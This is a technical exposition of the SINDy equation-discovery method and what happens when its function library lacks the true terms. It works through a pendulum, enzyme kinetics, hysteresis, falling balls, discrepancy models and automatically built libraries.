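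*PySINDy* (de Silva, Champion and colleagues, 2020) reports that SINDy's inventors showed the method can recover the first few terms of the true function's Taylor series around zero when the library is polynomial but the law is not. A Taylor series writes a function as an endless sum of powers, which for the sine is $\theta - \theta^3/6 + \theta^5/120 - \ldots$ The pendulum shows how close the fitted weights come to those terms, and what happens when someone relies on the result.

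### The weights when a term is missing

Write the measured accelerations as a column of numbers $\mathbf{y}$. Suppose that the true law combines some terms that are in the library, with weights $\boldsymbol\xi$, and some that are not. Put the missing terms in a separate matrix $\mathbf{\Phi}$ with weights $\boldsymbol\beta$, so that

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{\Theta}\boldsymbol\xi + \mathbf{\Phi}\boldsymbol\beta.$$

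Least squares knows only $\mathbf{\Theta}$ and returns $\hat{\boldsymbol\xi} = (\mathbf{\Theta}^\top\mathbf{\Theta})^{-1}\mathbf{\Theta}^\top\mathbf{y}$. Substituting the expression for $\mathbf{y}$ gives

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\xi} = \boldsymbol\xi + (\mathbf{\Theta}^\top\mathbf{\Theta})^{-1}\mathbf{\Theta}^\top\mathbf{\Phi}\boldsymbol\beta.$$

The fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error, which is the set of weights least squares would return if used to approximate the missing terms with the library terms. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

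Collecting more data averages out the noise but hardly changes this error, even with a thousand times more measurements from the same range of angles. Changing the range does affect the error, because both matrices hold the terms' values at the sampled states. The error disappears only if the products of the missing terms and the library terms average to zero over the data.

Now give SINDy a library of two terms, $\theta$ and $\theta^3$, for the equation $\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$. Neither term is in the true law, so $\boldsymbol\xi$ is zero and the fitted weights consist entirely of error. Suppose that the measured angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian (57 degrees to either side). The formula then needs only a few averages. The average of $\theta^2$ is 1/3, that of $\theta^4$ is 1/5 and that of $\theta^6$ is 1/7, while $\theta\sin\theta$ averages 0.30117 and $\theta^3\sin\theta$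 averages 0.17710. The imitation of the sine is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/5 \\ 1/5 & 1/7 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0.30117 \\ 0.17710 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 18.75 & -26.25 \\ -26.25 & 43.75 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.30117 \\ 0.17710 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.998 \\ -0.158 \end{pmatrix}.$$

SINDy returns $\ddot\theta = -0.998\,\theta + 0.158\,\theta^3$. The coefficients are close, but not equal, to those of the first two terms in the Taylor series of $-\sin\theta$, which are −1 and 0.167.

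The same calculation for other ranges gives the following equations. The third column compares the typical error of the fitted acceleration with the typical size of the true one. The last column is the angle at which the pendulum can balance upside down, where the acceleration is zero.

| Angles in the data | Fitted acceleration | Typical error | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | $-1.000\,\theta + 0.164\,\theta^3$ | 0.004% | 2.47 |
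| −1 to 1 | $-0.998\,\theta + 0.158\,\theta^3$ | 0.06% | 2.52 |
| −2 to 2 | $-0.972\,\theta + 0.133\,\theta^3$ | 1% | 2.70 |
| −3 to 3 | $-0.878\,\theta + 0.099\,\theta^3$ | 8% | 2.98 |
| True law | $-\sin\theta$ | none | 3.14 |

The error for angles up to 1 radian is about one part in 1,700, so no realistic test on new data from that range would reveal that the sine is missing. The same mechanism probably explains why SINDy scored a perfect $R^2$ on some small loops in the atmosphere experiment described earlier, even without any true terms.

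The fitted equations are inaccurate near the top. A real pendulum released from rest at 2.6 radians, about 149 degrees from the bottom, falls back with an acceleration of 0.52. The equation fitted on −1 to 1 gives an acceleration of 0.18 in the opposite direction, so the pendulum would swing up toward the top. The equation fitted on −2 to 2 gives the right direction but only about a third of the true acceleration.

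In the fitted equation, a pendulum that swings past the balance point does not come round to the other side, because the cubic term grows without limit and sends the angle to infinity in a finite time. This can happen even if the motion starts at the bottom. With a starting speed of 1.8, a real pendulum rises to 128 degrees and swings back. In the equation fitted on −1 to 1, a starting speed of 1.78 is enough to pass the false balance point, so a start at 1.8 sends the angle to infinity.

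The cut-off can make the equation worse. One example in *PySINDy* uses a cut-off of 0.1, which is a plausible choice here too. On the data from −3 to 3, the cubic weight is 0.099, just under the cut-off, so the program deletes the cubic term and fits again with $\theta$ alone. The result is $\ddot\theta = -0.346\,\theta$, which has no upright balance point and gives swings of every size the same period. The program returned this worse equation even though the wider data contained more information about the sine.

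### Signs that a term is missing

The table contains one useful warning sign, which is that the weights change with the range of the data. If the library had included the sine, its weight would have been −1 in every row. The drift follows a simple rule. The largest part of the sine that the two terms leave out is $\theta^5/120$, and for angles spread evenly from $-a$ to $a$, the closest imitation of $\theta^5$ is $\tfrac{10}{9}a^2\theta^3 - \tfrac{5}{21}a^4\theta$. Adding one 120th of this to the first two Taylor terms gives

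$$\sin\theta \approx \left(1 - \frac{a^4}{504}\right)\theta - \left(\frac{1}{6} - \frac{a^2}{108}\right)\theta^3.$$

Doubling the range therefore multiplies the drift in the cubic weight by about four. An analyst can check for this drift by fitting the inner half of the data separately. The weights also depend on how the angles are spread within the range. A swinging pendulum spends more time near the ends of its swing, so a real recording would give slightly different numbers from those in the table.

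De Silva and colleagues describe other signs that a library cannot express the dynamics with a few terms. In such cases, SINDy tends to keep many terms, often with weights of vastly different sizes, and the error is still large. The pendulum fits show neither sign, because a library of two terms can't produce a long equation and the error within the range is tiny. The signs appear when the library is large enough for the regression to assemble a complicated substitute.

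Nguyen and Flores (2026), in *Observable-Reduction-Guided Sparse Regression for Partially Observed Active-Quiescent Systems*, give a clear case. They simulated a population of cells that either divide or lie dormant, and they assumed that an experimenter can count only the dividing cells, $v$. New cells appear at a rate of $1.5\,v^2/(1+v^2)$, which rises at first and levels off as $v$ grows. Because nobody counts the dormant cells, the equation for $v$ involves its acceleration:

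$$\ddot{v} = \frac{3v}{(1+v^2)^2}\,\dot{v} - 0.65\,\dot{v} + 0.6\,\frac{v^2}{1+v^2}.$$

Nguyen and Flores fitted a polynomial library to data from the early phase of growth, when $v$ is small. The resulting equation had a small error on those data and contained 13 terms, with coefficients from about 0.0003 to 6 in size. Five of the terms match the expansion of the true equation in powers of $v$: $-0.65\,\dot v$, $0.6\,v^2$, $3v\dot v$, $-6v^3\dot v$ and $-0.592\,v^4$ (the exact coefficient of the last is −0.6). This agrees with the report that SINDy recovers the first terms of a Taylor series. The other eight match nothing in the series up to the fourth degree and seem to make up for the higher powers that the library lacks.

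They also fitted a simpler polynomial equation for $\dot v$ itself, and its weights ran from −17.4 to about 20 million. With no dividing cells at all, this equation gives a growth rate of −17.4, so the number of cells would have to fall below zero. (This fit had a second handicap, because $\dot v$ depends on the dormant cells, which were not among the measurements.)

The errors of both polynomial equations rose sharply when Nguyen and Flores applied them to later phases of growth. A library of 26 terms that included the true ones produced an equation with exactly the three right terms, which predicted all phases with almost no error. This is a best case, because the data had no noise and the library listed the exact constants inside the fractions. The warning is still useful, since the polynomial fits showed the large error that de Silva and colleagues mention only when the data moved to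 a new phase. Nguyen and Flores likewise accept a low error as evidence of the right mechanism only if the weights also make biological sense and the equation holds in other conditions.

Each of these signs can also have another cause. Weights of very different sizes may only reflect the units. If the pendulum's angle is in degrees, the cubic weight for the range −1 to 1 radian becomes 0.00005, because the cubes of angles in degrees are so large, and almost any cut-off would delete the cubic term. For this reason, the supplement by Brunton and colleagues recommends rescaling the columns of the library matrix in many cases, especially when the measured values are small, which makes their powers tiny.

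The terms in the discovered equation can also change with the data when the library has no gap. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds a regular train of vortices. Three numbers summarize the flow, with $x$ and $y$ tracking the vortices and $z$ tracking a slower change in the average flow. The accepted model contains products such as $xz$. Once the flow has settled into its rhythm, $z$ stays close to $x^2 + y^2$, so $xz$ and $x(x^2+y^2)$ are nearly equal in every sample. Given only settled data, SINDy returned an equation with cubic terms in $x$ and $y$. After the researchers added data from before the flow settled, it returned the correct products. The library contained both kinds of term each time.

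Unstable weights therefore indicate a problem with the library or the data, and the pendulum can have both problems at once. If the analyst notices the drift and adds $\sin\theta$ to the library, next to $\theta$ and $\theta^3$, a fit to perfect data gives the sine a weight of −1 and the other two terms a weight of 0. But for angles between −1 and 1, the other two terms together match the sine to within a typical error of 0.0003. With 1,000 measured accelerations, each off by about 0.01, the standard error of the sine's weight is then about 1, as large as the weight itself. For angles from −2 to 2 the match is worse and the standard error falls to about 0.04, so adding the sine helps only if the pendulum also swings far enough.

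### When a polynomial is good enough

De Silva and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the system to choose the library. When there is no such knowledge, they consider polynomials a good starting point, because the Taylor series of a smooth function converges quickly. They advise starting with a small library, perhaps only linear terms, and adding quadratic and cubic terms until the equation performs well enough. *Ensemble-SINDy*, a paper on a version of the method for scarce and noisy data, contains the same advice and a warning that the library may not describe the system well.

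One reason to start with a small library is that its columns become harder to tell apart as their number grows. Brunton and colleagues saw this with a system of three linear equations, two for a decaying oscillation and one for a simple decay. SINDy found the equations when the library held polynomials up to the second or third degree. When it also held terms of the fourth or fifth degree, the answer was no longer unique, because combinations of powers of one decaying exponential can approximate another exponential. For example, at $t = 1$ the average of $e^{-0.2t}$ and $e^{-0.4t}$ is 0.745, and $e^{-0.3t}$ is 0.741.

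Enlarging a polynomial library also does not bring the equation steadily closer to the true law. If the pendulum's library gains $\theta^5$, the error between −1 and 1 falls by a factor of more than 100. The fitted acceleration is then about

$$-1.000\,\theta + 0.1665\,\theta^3 - 0.0080\,\theta^5,$$

and this expression is zero only at $\theta = 0$. The upright balance point, which the two-term equation put at 2.52, has disappeared. However hard one pushes this pendulum, it never goes over the top, whereas the two-term pendulum goes over too easily. An analyst who judged the library by its error within the range would prefer the three-term equation and would be wrong about whether a pendulum can rotate.

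The cubic stand-in works well for swings within the range of the data. For a swing that reaches 1 radian on either side, the equation fitted on −1 to 1 gives the period to within about 0.02%, while the usual textbook approximation, $\ddot\theta = -\theta$, is off by more than 6%. The cubic equation would be accurate enough for designing a clock, even though the law has a sine in it. The equation fitted on −2 to 2 covers more angles, but its period for the same swing is off by about 0.4%, because its weights are a compromise over a wider range.

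A polynomial is therefore a reasonable choice when the true function is smooth, the data cover every state the user will ask about, and the user wants predictions more than an explanation. To learn where the pendulum balances or what force acts on it, the user needs either the sine in the library or measurements from near the top.

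## Enzyme rate laws and friction, which polynomial libraries cannot express

Adding the sine to the pendulum's library takes one extra column. Other laws are harder to handle because they have an unknown constant inside a function, change abruptly when a part hits a stop or reverses direction, or depend on a quantity that nobody measured. Researchers have fit several such laws with SINDy, but each time they knew what kind of term was missing before they ran the regression.

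### A reaction that levels off

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. When there is little of the chemical that it acts on, doubling the concentration roughly doubles the speed of the reaction. When there is a lot, all the enzyme molecules are busy and the speed levels off. The Michaelis–Menten law describes this behavior. If $x$ is the concentration and the chemical flows in at a steady rate $j$, then

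$$\dot{x} = j - \frac{Vx}{K + x},$$

where $V$ is the fastest speed the reaction can reach and $K$ is the concentration at which it runs at half that speed. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use $j = 0.6$, $V = 1.5$ and $K = 0.3$.

No polynomial equals the fraction $1.5x/(0.3 + x)$, even over a short range of concentrations. Suppose that some polynomial $p(x)$ did. Then $p(x)(0.3 + x)$ would equal $1.5x$ throughout that range, and two polynomials that agree throughout a range agree everywhere. But at $x = -0.3$ the left side is 0 and the right side is −0.45. Adding the fraction to the library works only if the analyst already knows $K$, the constant in the denominator, which is 0.3 here.

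Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, tried ordinary SINDy on this law with a polynomial library and noise-free data. It returned

$$\dot{x} = 0.591 - 4.74x + 13.1x^2 - 27.6x^3 + 37.0x^4 - 22.8x^5.$$

They compared this with the Taylor series of the law around zero, which begins $0.6 - 5x + 16.7x^2 - 55.6x^3$, and concluded that SINDy had found the first three terms and missed the later ones by a wide margin. The range of the data explains the weights better. The concentration started at 0.241 and fell toward 0.2, where the inflow and the reaction balance, so every sample lay between those values. Expanding the law around 0.22, the middle of that range, and collecting the powers of $x$ gives six weights that are all within 0.4% of SINDy's. The 5 in the true series is $V/K$, which is meaningful to a biochemist, but SINDy's 4.74 only reflects where the samples lay. At $x = 1$ the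 fitted equation has the concentration falling at a rate of 4.5, about eight times the true rate of 0.55.

### Multiplying out the denominator

Mangan, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring biological networks by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, removed the fraction by algebra. Multiplying both sides of the law by $0.3 + x$ and collecting everything on one side gives

$$0.18 - 0.9x - 0.3\dot{x} - x\dot{x} = 0.$$

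The constant $K$, which was inside the fraction, is now an ordinary weight, but the library must also contain the rate of change, $\dot{x}$. For the enzyme, Mangan and colleagues used the powers of $x$ from zero to four and the same five terms multiplied by $\dot{x}$, which makes ten columns, whereas a list of all possible fractions would have been far too long to compute. They call the method implicit SINDy because the equation no longer has $\dot{x}$ alone on one side.

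Ordinary regression fails on this equation because its right side is zero. Setting every weight to zero fits perfectly and explains nothing. Mangan and colleagues therefore compute the null space of the library matrix, which is the set of all weight vectors that make the columns cancel out, and search it for the non-zero vector with the fewest terms. The search produces several candidates of different lengths, and the analyst picks the length at which the error suddenly drops. For the enzyme, the error fell from about 0.01 to 0.00001 at four terms. The result was

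$$\dot{x} = \frac{0.1295 - 0.6474x}{0.2158 + 0.7194x},$$

and dividing top and bottom by 0.7194 gives back the true constants.

This took two simulated recordings. A model of a gene circuit that makes bacteria take up DNA from their surroundings needed 40. That model has two variables and a library of 56 terms, ten of which belong in the harder equation. The method recovered the model's constants to within 2%. The largest test was a seven-variable model of how yeast breaks down sugar. Its library had 3,432 terms, and the method picked the correct seven for one of the equations. Another yeast equation needed more than twice as many measurements as the other two that contain fractions.

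Mangan and colleagues also note that the error does not drop sharply if the library lacks a power that the law needs, so an analyst can keep raising the degree until it does. The pendulum fits gave no such warning sign, although noise would probably blur the sign that Mangan and colleagues describe too.

The idea of looking for fractions came from chemistry. When some reactions in a network are much faster than others, the fast ones stay in balance, and the equations for the slow ones contain ratios of polynomials. Multiplying out the denominator works for any such ratio, but not for a square root or an exponential with an unknown rate.

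Noise is the main weakness of implicit SINDy. With exact data, some combinations of columns cancel exactly. Noise turns these into near cancellations that are hard to tell from accidental ones, and it also enters half of the columns through $\dot{x}$. Mangan and colleagues call the method robust in their introduction, but in their conclusions they list robustness to noise as a remaining challenge, and they report no figures for it.

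### Moving one term across

Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton's method, SINDy-PI, avoids the null space. If the analyst knew that $x\dot{x}$ was in the law, that term could go on the left:

$$x\dot{x} = 0.18 - 0.9x - 0.3\dot{x}.$$

This is an ordinary sparse regression, and setting every weight to zero no longer solves it. Since nobody knows in advance which terms belong in the equation, the program runs a separate regression for each candidate term and keeps the equation that best predicts the rates of change in held-out data. A term that doesn't belong usually gives a long equation with a large error, while several terms that do belong give versions of the same short equation, which the analyst can check against one another.

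Kaheman and colleagues compared SINDy-PI with implicit SINDy on the enzyme law, using the same ten columns, 2,400 simulated runs and 23 noise levels. SINDy-PI recovered the law with more than 100,000 times as much noise as implicit SINDy could tolerate. On the hardest of the yeast equations, it needed about a twelfth as much data as implicit SINDy.

The noise SINDy-PI can handle depends on the constants. It worked with noise of size 0.1 when $K$ was 10, but only 0.001 when $K$ was 0.01. A small $K$ makes some of the weights tiny (0.006 and 0.01 in this case), and the cut-off tends to delete tiny weights. Near the noise limit, the equations also pick up surplus factors, which is possible because a law multiplied through by any short polynomial is still true. With $K = 0.1$ and noise of 0.01, the returned equation had a factor of $x - 5.4132$ in the numerator and $x - 5.4144$ in the denominator.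 These almost cancel, so they barely affect the error, but they make the equation divide by zero at a concentration inside the range of the data.

Kaheman and colleagues compared SINDy-PI with PDE-FIND, a relative of SINDy for equations in space and time, on a wave equation whose right side contains the fraction $2g/(1+u)$. Here $u$ is the height of the wave and $g$ sets the strength of the term. PDE-FIND's library had no such fraction, so when $g$ was small, it compensated by adjusting the weights of the other terms. When $g$ was large, it returned an overfitted equation, while SINDy-PI identified the fraction correctly.

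For a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, SINDy-PI needed a library of more than 40 trigonometric and polynomial terms. The SINDy-PI paper describes building this library as the most challenging part of the example, since it had to contain the right terms without growing so large that the columns became hard to tell apart. To keep it small, the researchers included trigonometric functions only of the two angles, a choice that relied on prior knowledge of pendulums. SINDy-PI then found the right equations with noise of 0.005. With ten times that noise, it returned $\ddot\phi_2 = 70.9\sin(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$ for the lower arm, whose true equation is a fraction with four terms in the numerator.

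### Stops, hysteresis and a hidden tank

The enzyme and pendulum data came from simulations in which every variable was available. In *SINDy vs Hard Nonlinearities and Hidden Dynamics*, Raffa Ugolini, Breschi and colleagues (2024) tested SINDy on three standard datasets without those advantages, two from real equipment and one from a simulation.

One of the real machines places electronic components on circuit boards. Its head moves up and down and stops abruptly at both ends of its travel. The data cover the head's position and the motor voltage over 15 seconds. With a library of second-degree polynomials, SINDy returned an equation for the head's velocity that scored 76%. (The score is $R^2$ with negative values set to zero.) The predicted motion was too slow and lacked both the oscillations and the flat stretches at the stops. The researchers then treated the velocity as a second variable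 and looked for an equation for the acceleration, as is usual for mechanical systems. With the same library, SINDy then scored 94%, while two methods built for systems that switch between modes scored 75% and 83%. The library has no term for a stop, but the equation approximates one well enough for prediction.

The simulated dataset uses the Bouc–Wen model, which describes a vibrating part with hysteresis: the force on it depends on its past motion as well as its present position, as happens with dry friction in a joint. If $y$ is the position, $u$ the applied force and $z$ the hidden force, the equations are

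$$m\ddot{y} = u - c\dot{y} - ky - z, \qquad \dot{z} = \alpha\dot{y} - \beta\left(\gamma|\dot{y}|z + \delta\dot{y}|z|\right).$$

A polynomial library cannot express the absolute values, because a polynomial that equals $v$ for every positive $v$ also equals $v$ for negative $v$, where $|v|$ is $-v$. The library also has no column for $z$, because nobody measures it.

Raffa Ugolini and colleagues dealt with both problems by using the known form of the equations. They guessed $m$, $c$ and $k$, calculated $z$ from the left equation, and ran SINDy on $\dot{z}$ with a library of products of $\dot{y}$, $z$, $|\dot{y}|$ and $|z|$. An optimizer repeated this for many guesses and kept the guess with the smallest error on validation data. For comparison, they ran SINDy without $z$ and, separately, with the true values of $m$, $c$ and $k$. The table gives the typical errors in position, in units of 0.0001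 meters.

| Model | Slow sine wave | Mixed frequencies | Frequency sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden force | 10.99 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| Hidden force, guessed constants | 11.26 | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| Hidden force, true constants | 8.87 | 2.52 | 3.03 |

Only the model with the true constants had the right terms in the equation for $\dot{z}$. The model with guessed constants had an extra term, $|z||\dot{y}|$, but had the smallest error on two of the three tests. Its printed equations also imply a stiffness $k$ of about 73,000 and a mass of 2.6, while the true values are 50,000 and 2.

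This may be partly because these errors offset each other. For small movements, $z$ grows in proportion to $y$, so the hidden force acts like a second spring of stiffness $\alpha$, and the natural frequency depends on $(k + \alpha)/m$. This ratio is about 53,800 in the model with guessed constants and 54,900 in the other. Forcing at mixed frequencies mostly tests whether a model vibrates at the right rate, and both do. The slow sine wave tests the hysteresis more directly, and the wrong model did worst there.

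In the remaining dataset, a pump feeds an upper tank, which drains into a lower one, and only the lower tank's level is measured. Water leaves a tank at a speed proportional to the square root of its depth. No polynomial is a square root, because the square of a polynomial has even degree and $x$ has degree 1. A polynomial library of the pump voltage and the measured level scored 73%. Adding their square roots lowered the score to 53%. Using the level's velocity as a second variable, which had worked for the circuit-board machine, gave a score of 0%.

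Raffa Ugolini and colleagues again addressed this by supplying physics. They assumed the form of the upper tank's equation and the level at which it overflows, guessed its constants, simulated its level and added that level to the library. The score rose to 93% with or without square roots in the library. The validation error was slightly lower without them (0.356 against 0.383), so a user choosing by error would pick the polynomial, which the researchers themselves label the wrong model.

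They take the version with square roots as evidence that SINDy can discover this nonlinearity when the library contains the right functions. The printed weights support this only weakly. The true equation for the lower tank has two terms, but the recovered one has four. It also gives the square root of the tank's own level a weight of +42, although draining should make that weight negative. The regression therefore did not recover the law even though the library contained the functions it needed.

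### Balls dropped from a bridge

Air resistance is a form of friction with a well-known law, so it is a good test on real measurements. In June 2013 experimenters dropped a set of balls, twice each, from about 35 meters up on the Alex Fraser Bridge in Vancouver, and filmed the falls with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames a second. De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019) analyzed ten of these balls in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, using a library of every product of height and velocity up to the third degree. They included height to put themselves in the position of someone who did not know the physics.

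Drag grows roughly with the square of the velocity at the speeds of most of the measurements. The library included $v^2$, but SINDy did not select it consistently. When SINDy fitted each ball separately, most of the equations wrongly included a force that depended on height, and two included no air resistance.

The researchers then assumed that similar balls obey similar laws, and changed the algorithm to either keep or delete each term for all the balls together. Every equation now had just a constant and a term in $v$. For one whiffle ball the result was $\ddot{x} = -9.81 - 0.56v$, which is plausible because velocity is negative during a fall, so a negative coefficient slows the ball. For the blue basketball it was $\ddot{x} = -6.71 + 0.15v$, in which the air pushes the ball downward harder the faster it falls. Seven of the 20 equations have this wrong sign.

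Noise is part of the explanation, but simulations showed that the cut-off also matters. When de Silva and colleagues added a $v^2$ term with a weight of about 0.1 to simulated falls, SINDy missed it even without noise because the weight was below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off let in false terms of higher degree. They also simulated a more realistic drag, which is roughly proportional to $v$ at low speeds and to $v^2$ at high speeds, and whose formula contains fractions that the library lacks. SINDy never picked $v^2$ for this drag, no matter how many measurements it had. They write that SINDy would probably need a richer library to resolve such drag.

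The equations with linear drag predicted the second drop about as well as those with both linear and quadratic drag, so comparing prediction errors did not distinguish them. Forecasts to 15 seconds did show differences between some models. In a longer equation that SINDy had overfitted to the golf ball, the predicted speed grew without limit after about seven seconds.

*Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022), a method that builds formulas from operators, later used the same drops. It fitted height as a function of time on the first two seconds and predicted the rest better than three formulas from the physics literature. This avoids the library, but a curve of height against time does not identify the force.

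### Fitting what a known model leaves out

The drag on the balls is an example of a discrepancy, the part of the measurements that a known law (here constant gravity) does not explain. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019) sets out a way to fit it with SINDy. If $f(x)$ is the known model, the program subtracts its output from the measured rate of change,

$$\delta = \dot{x} - f(x),$$

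and runs the sparse regression on $\delta$ instead of $\dot{x}$. The difference $\delta$ can come from a missing term, from wrong constants in the known model or from measurement error, and the regression sees only their sum.

*Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) recommends correcting the rates of change when the known equations are incomplete. When the equations are right but the predictions still differ from the measurements, it recommends modeling the error in the predicted state directly.

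Subtracting a known part $f$ helps most when $f$ contains a term that the library lacks, such as the pendulum's sine. If the library already contains every term of $f$, least squares gives the same total equation with or without the subtraction, because each weight shifts by the amount subtracted. The cut-off can still make a difference, since it then acts on smaller weights.

Suppose that a pendulum also feels air drag, so that

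$$\dot\omega = -\sin\theta - 0.12\,\omega|\omega|.$$

The absolute value makes the drag oppose the motion in both directions. A falling ball doesn't need it because the ball moves only one way. An analyst who knows the first term can subtract it, leaving only the drag. If the library contains $\omega|\omega|$, regression on clean data then recovers the drag term with a weight of −0.12.

If the library contains only powers of $\omega$, the omitted-variable calculation from the pendulum section applies again. For speeds spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correction is

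$$-0.0375\,\omega - 0.0875\,\omega^3,$$

with a typical error of about 4% of the drag. It looks like a discovery of linear and cubic friction, neither of which exists. At a speed of 3 it gives more than twice the true drag. With a cut-off of 0.1, the program would delete both terms and return no correction at all, although it would have kept the true term. So the method finds a missing term only if the library can express it, and otherwise finds another approximation, just as SINDy does without the known model.

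Another problem arises when the known model has constants to fit. Suppose a spring has an extra stiffening force equal to $x^3$, and the positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Fitting an ordinary linear spring first overestimates its stiffness by 0.6, because $0.6x$ is the best linear approximation of $x^3$. This leaves $x^3 - 0.6x$, and fitting that with a library that contains only $x^3$ gives the term a weight of 0.16 instead of 1.

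*Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (2026) addresses this by requiring that a missing term not distort the constants of the known model. Its method also checks whether anything is missing and looks for the region where the model fails. The test system is an oscillator with a cubic force that acts only within one band of operation. The method assumes that the missing part is a short combination of library terms, which is true of the cubic force, so the test cannot show how the method would handle a force outside the library.

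*Data assimilation and discrepancy modeling with shallow recurrent decoders* (2025), which fits the gap between a simulation and a real system, agrees with the tank and hysteresis results. It notes that the correction with the smallest error tends to include extra functions that may deviate from the true process, and it calls recovering the exact missing terms an open problem. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* notes that constructing the library typically takes some prior knowledge of the system. For the drag on the pendulum, that would mean knowing that friction reverses with the direction of motion, and so including $\omega|\omega|$ in the library before looking at the data.

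## Libraries built from the data instead of by hand

An analyst who doesn't know whether friction belongs in the library as $\omega$, $\omega^3$ or $\omega|\omega|$ could include all three, along with every other term that seems possible, and let sparse regression set most of the weights to zero. But such libraries grow quickly. For a system with two variables, the products up to the third degree make 10 terms, and multiplying each by the sine and cosine of either variable adds 40 more. With three variables, the same method gives 140 terms in total.

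Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, ran SINDy with this kind of library on simulated data from six systems, most of it noisy. One system was a damped harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that slowly comes to rest. Its equations contain 3 operations (additions, multiplications and so on), but SINDy's median answer contained 92. The median was 187 operations instead of 4 for a damped pendulum, and 274 instead of 6 for the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook model of a self-sustaining oscillation. When the researchers ran SINDy's equations forward in time, half of the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

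### Why extra terms do harm

Suppose that the measured rates of change equal $\mathbf{\Theta}\boldsymbol\xi$ plus random errors of size $\sigma$. Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, measure how firmly such data fix the weights with the Fisher information matrix, which for SINDy is

$$\mathbf{I} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\mathbf{\Theta}^\top\mathbf{\Theta}.$$

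Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a list of changes to the weights whose squares add up to 1. The data's information about the weights in this direction is $\|\mathbf{\Theta}\mathbf{u}\|^2/\sigma^2$. If the columns of $\mathbf{\Theta}$ nearly cancel when added in the proportions $\mathbf{u}$, then $\mathbf{\Theta}\mathbf{u}$ is close to zero, and adding a large multiple of $\mathbf{u}$ to the weights hardly changes the predictions. The least-squares estimate has a standard error of at least $\sigma/\|\mathbf{\Theta}\mathbf{u}\|$ in that direction. This near-cancellation is called collinearity, and it makes the regression ill-conditioned. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated columns.

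Another of the six systems, the Duffing oscillator, has two rest positions, and in the training data it stays near one of them, between 0.69 and 1.32. On that range some cubic polynomial matches $\sin x$ with a typical error of only 0.00003. With 4,000 accelerations spread evenly over the range, each off by about 0.01, the standard error of the sine's weight is about 6, while the smallest true weight in any of the six systems is 0.25. The Duffing equation contains no sine, but the regression could give the sine a weight of 5 and adjust the powers to compensate, which would work only within that range.

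A common safeguard is a ridge penalty, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of their squares to the error being minimized. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery for Nonlinear Liquid Film Flows*, Dooley, Bartók and colleagues (2026) point out that this penalty makes the weights of highly correlated terms similar instead of choosing between the terms. If two columns are almost identical and the true weight is 0.25, each column gets a weight of about 0.125. Basiri and Nicholson's cut-off was 0.21, so SINDy would delete both columns and lose the term.

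This may be what happened with the Duffing oscillator. The data had no noise and the library contained every true term, but SINDy's equation had an $R^2$ of only 0.50 on its training data. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 raised this to 0.987, but the $R^2$ on a new trajectory fell from 0.47 to −2.65. SINDy found exactly the right equation when the library contained only the ten polynomial terms.

Dooley and colleagues met the same problem in a simulation whose equation they knew. They simulated a thin film of liquid whose height $h$ obeys

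$$h_t = -h^3h_{xxxx} - 3h^2h_xh_{xxx},$$

where the subscripts stand for rates of change in time and along the film. A typical first library, in their description, holds powers of $h$, either alone or multiplied by one of the first four derivatives. The second term of the equation multiplies two derivatives together, so the library has to be larger still. Scaling the columns to a common size typically improved the conditioning by a factor of about ten, but the full regression was still often ill-conditioned. A smaller library would help, they write, at the price of making the method less useful for systems whose dynamics nobody knows. They keep the large library, repeat the regression on 200 random resamples of the data, and retain the terms that survive often enough.

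### Letting a search propose the terms

Basiri and Nicholson's method, AutoSINDy, uses symbolic regression to build the library and sparse regression to choose terms from it. PySR first searches three times for a formula for each variable's rate of change, each time on 400 points drawn at random from the 4,000 in the training data. AutoSINDy keeps the best formula of every length because a short formula that fits poorly may still contain a term from the true equation.

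The program then splits the formulas at their plus and minus signs and drops the multipliers, so that $3x^2 + 2\sin y$ yields the two terms $x^2$ and $\sin y$. It sorts the terms from simplest to most complex and adds each one to the library only if its correlation with every term already there is below a limit. So when two terms are nearly duplicates on the data, the program keeps the simpler one.

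The last stage is the weak form of SINDy, which avoids differentiating noisy measurements. It multiplies the equation for a variable $x$ by a bell-shaped function $\varphi(t)$ that is zero outside a short time window, and integrates. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $x$ to $\varphi$:

$$-\int \varphi'(t)\,x(t)\,dt = \sum_j \xi_j \int \varphi(t)\,\theta_j(\mathbf{x}(t))\,dt.$$

Each window gives one row of an ordinary sparse regression for the weights $\xi_j$. The derivative of $\varphi$ is known exactly, whereas rates of change estimated from the data are sensitive to noise. For the harmonic oscillator, 1% noise in the measurements produces a 45% error in the estimated rates, and 5% noise produces a 224% error. PySR still uses these estimated rates in the first stage.

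### How much the built library helped

Basiri and Nicholson tested five methods on the six systems, at eight noise levels from 0 to 20% of each variable's standard deviation, with 20 random seeds for each combination. That makes 960 trials per method. They counted a trial as a recovery if the equations predicted the rates of change on a new, noise-free trajectory with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

AutoSINDy passed this test in 89.7% of trials. The best of the established methods, ordinary SINDy with the large fixed library, passed in 45.0%. The weak form with the same fixed library passed in 25.9%, and PySR alone in 22.3%. A variant of AutoSINDy with ordinary SINDy as its last stage passed in 75.5%. At the highest noise level, AutoSINDy passed in 67.5% of trials, and no other method passed in more than 1.7%.

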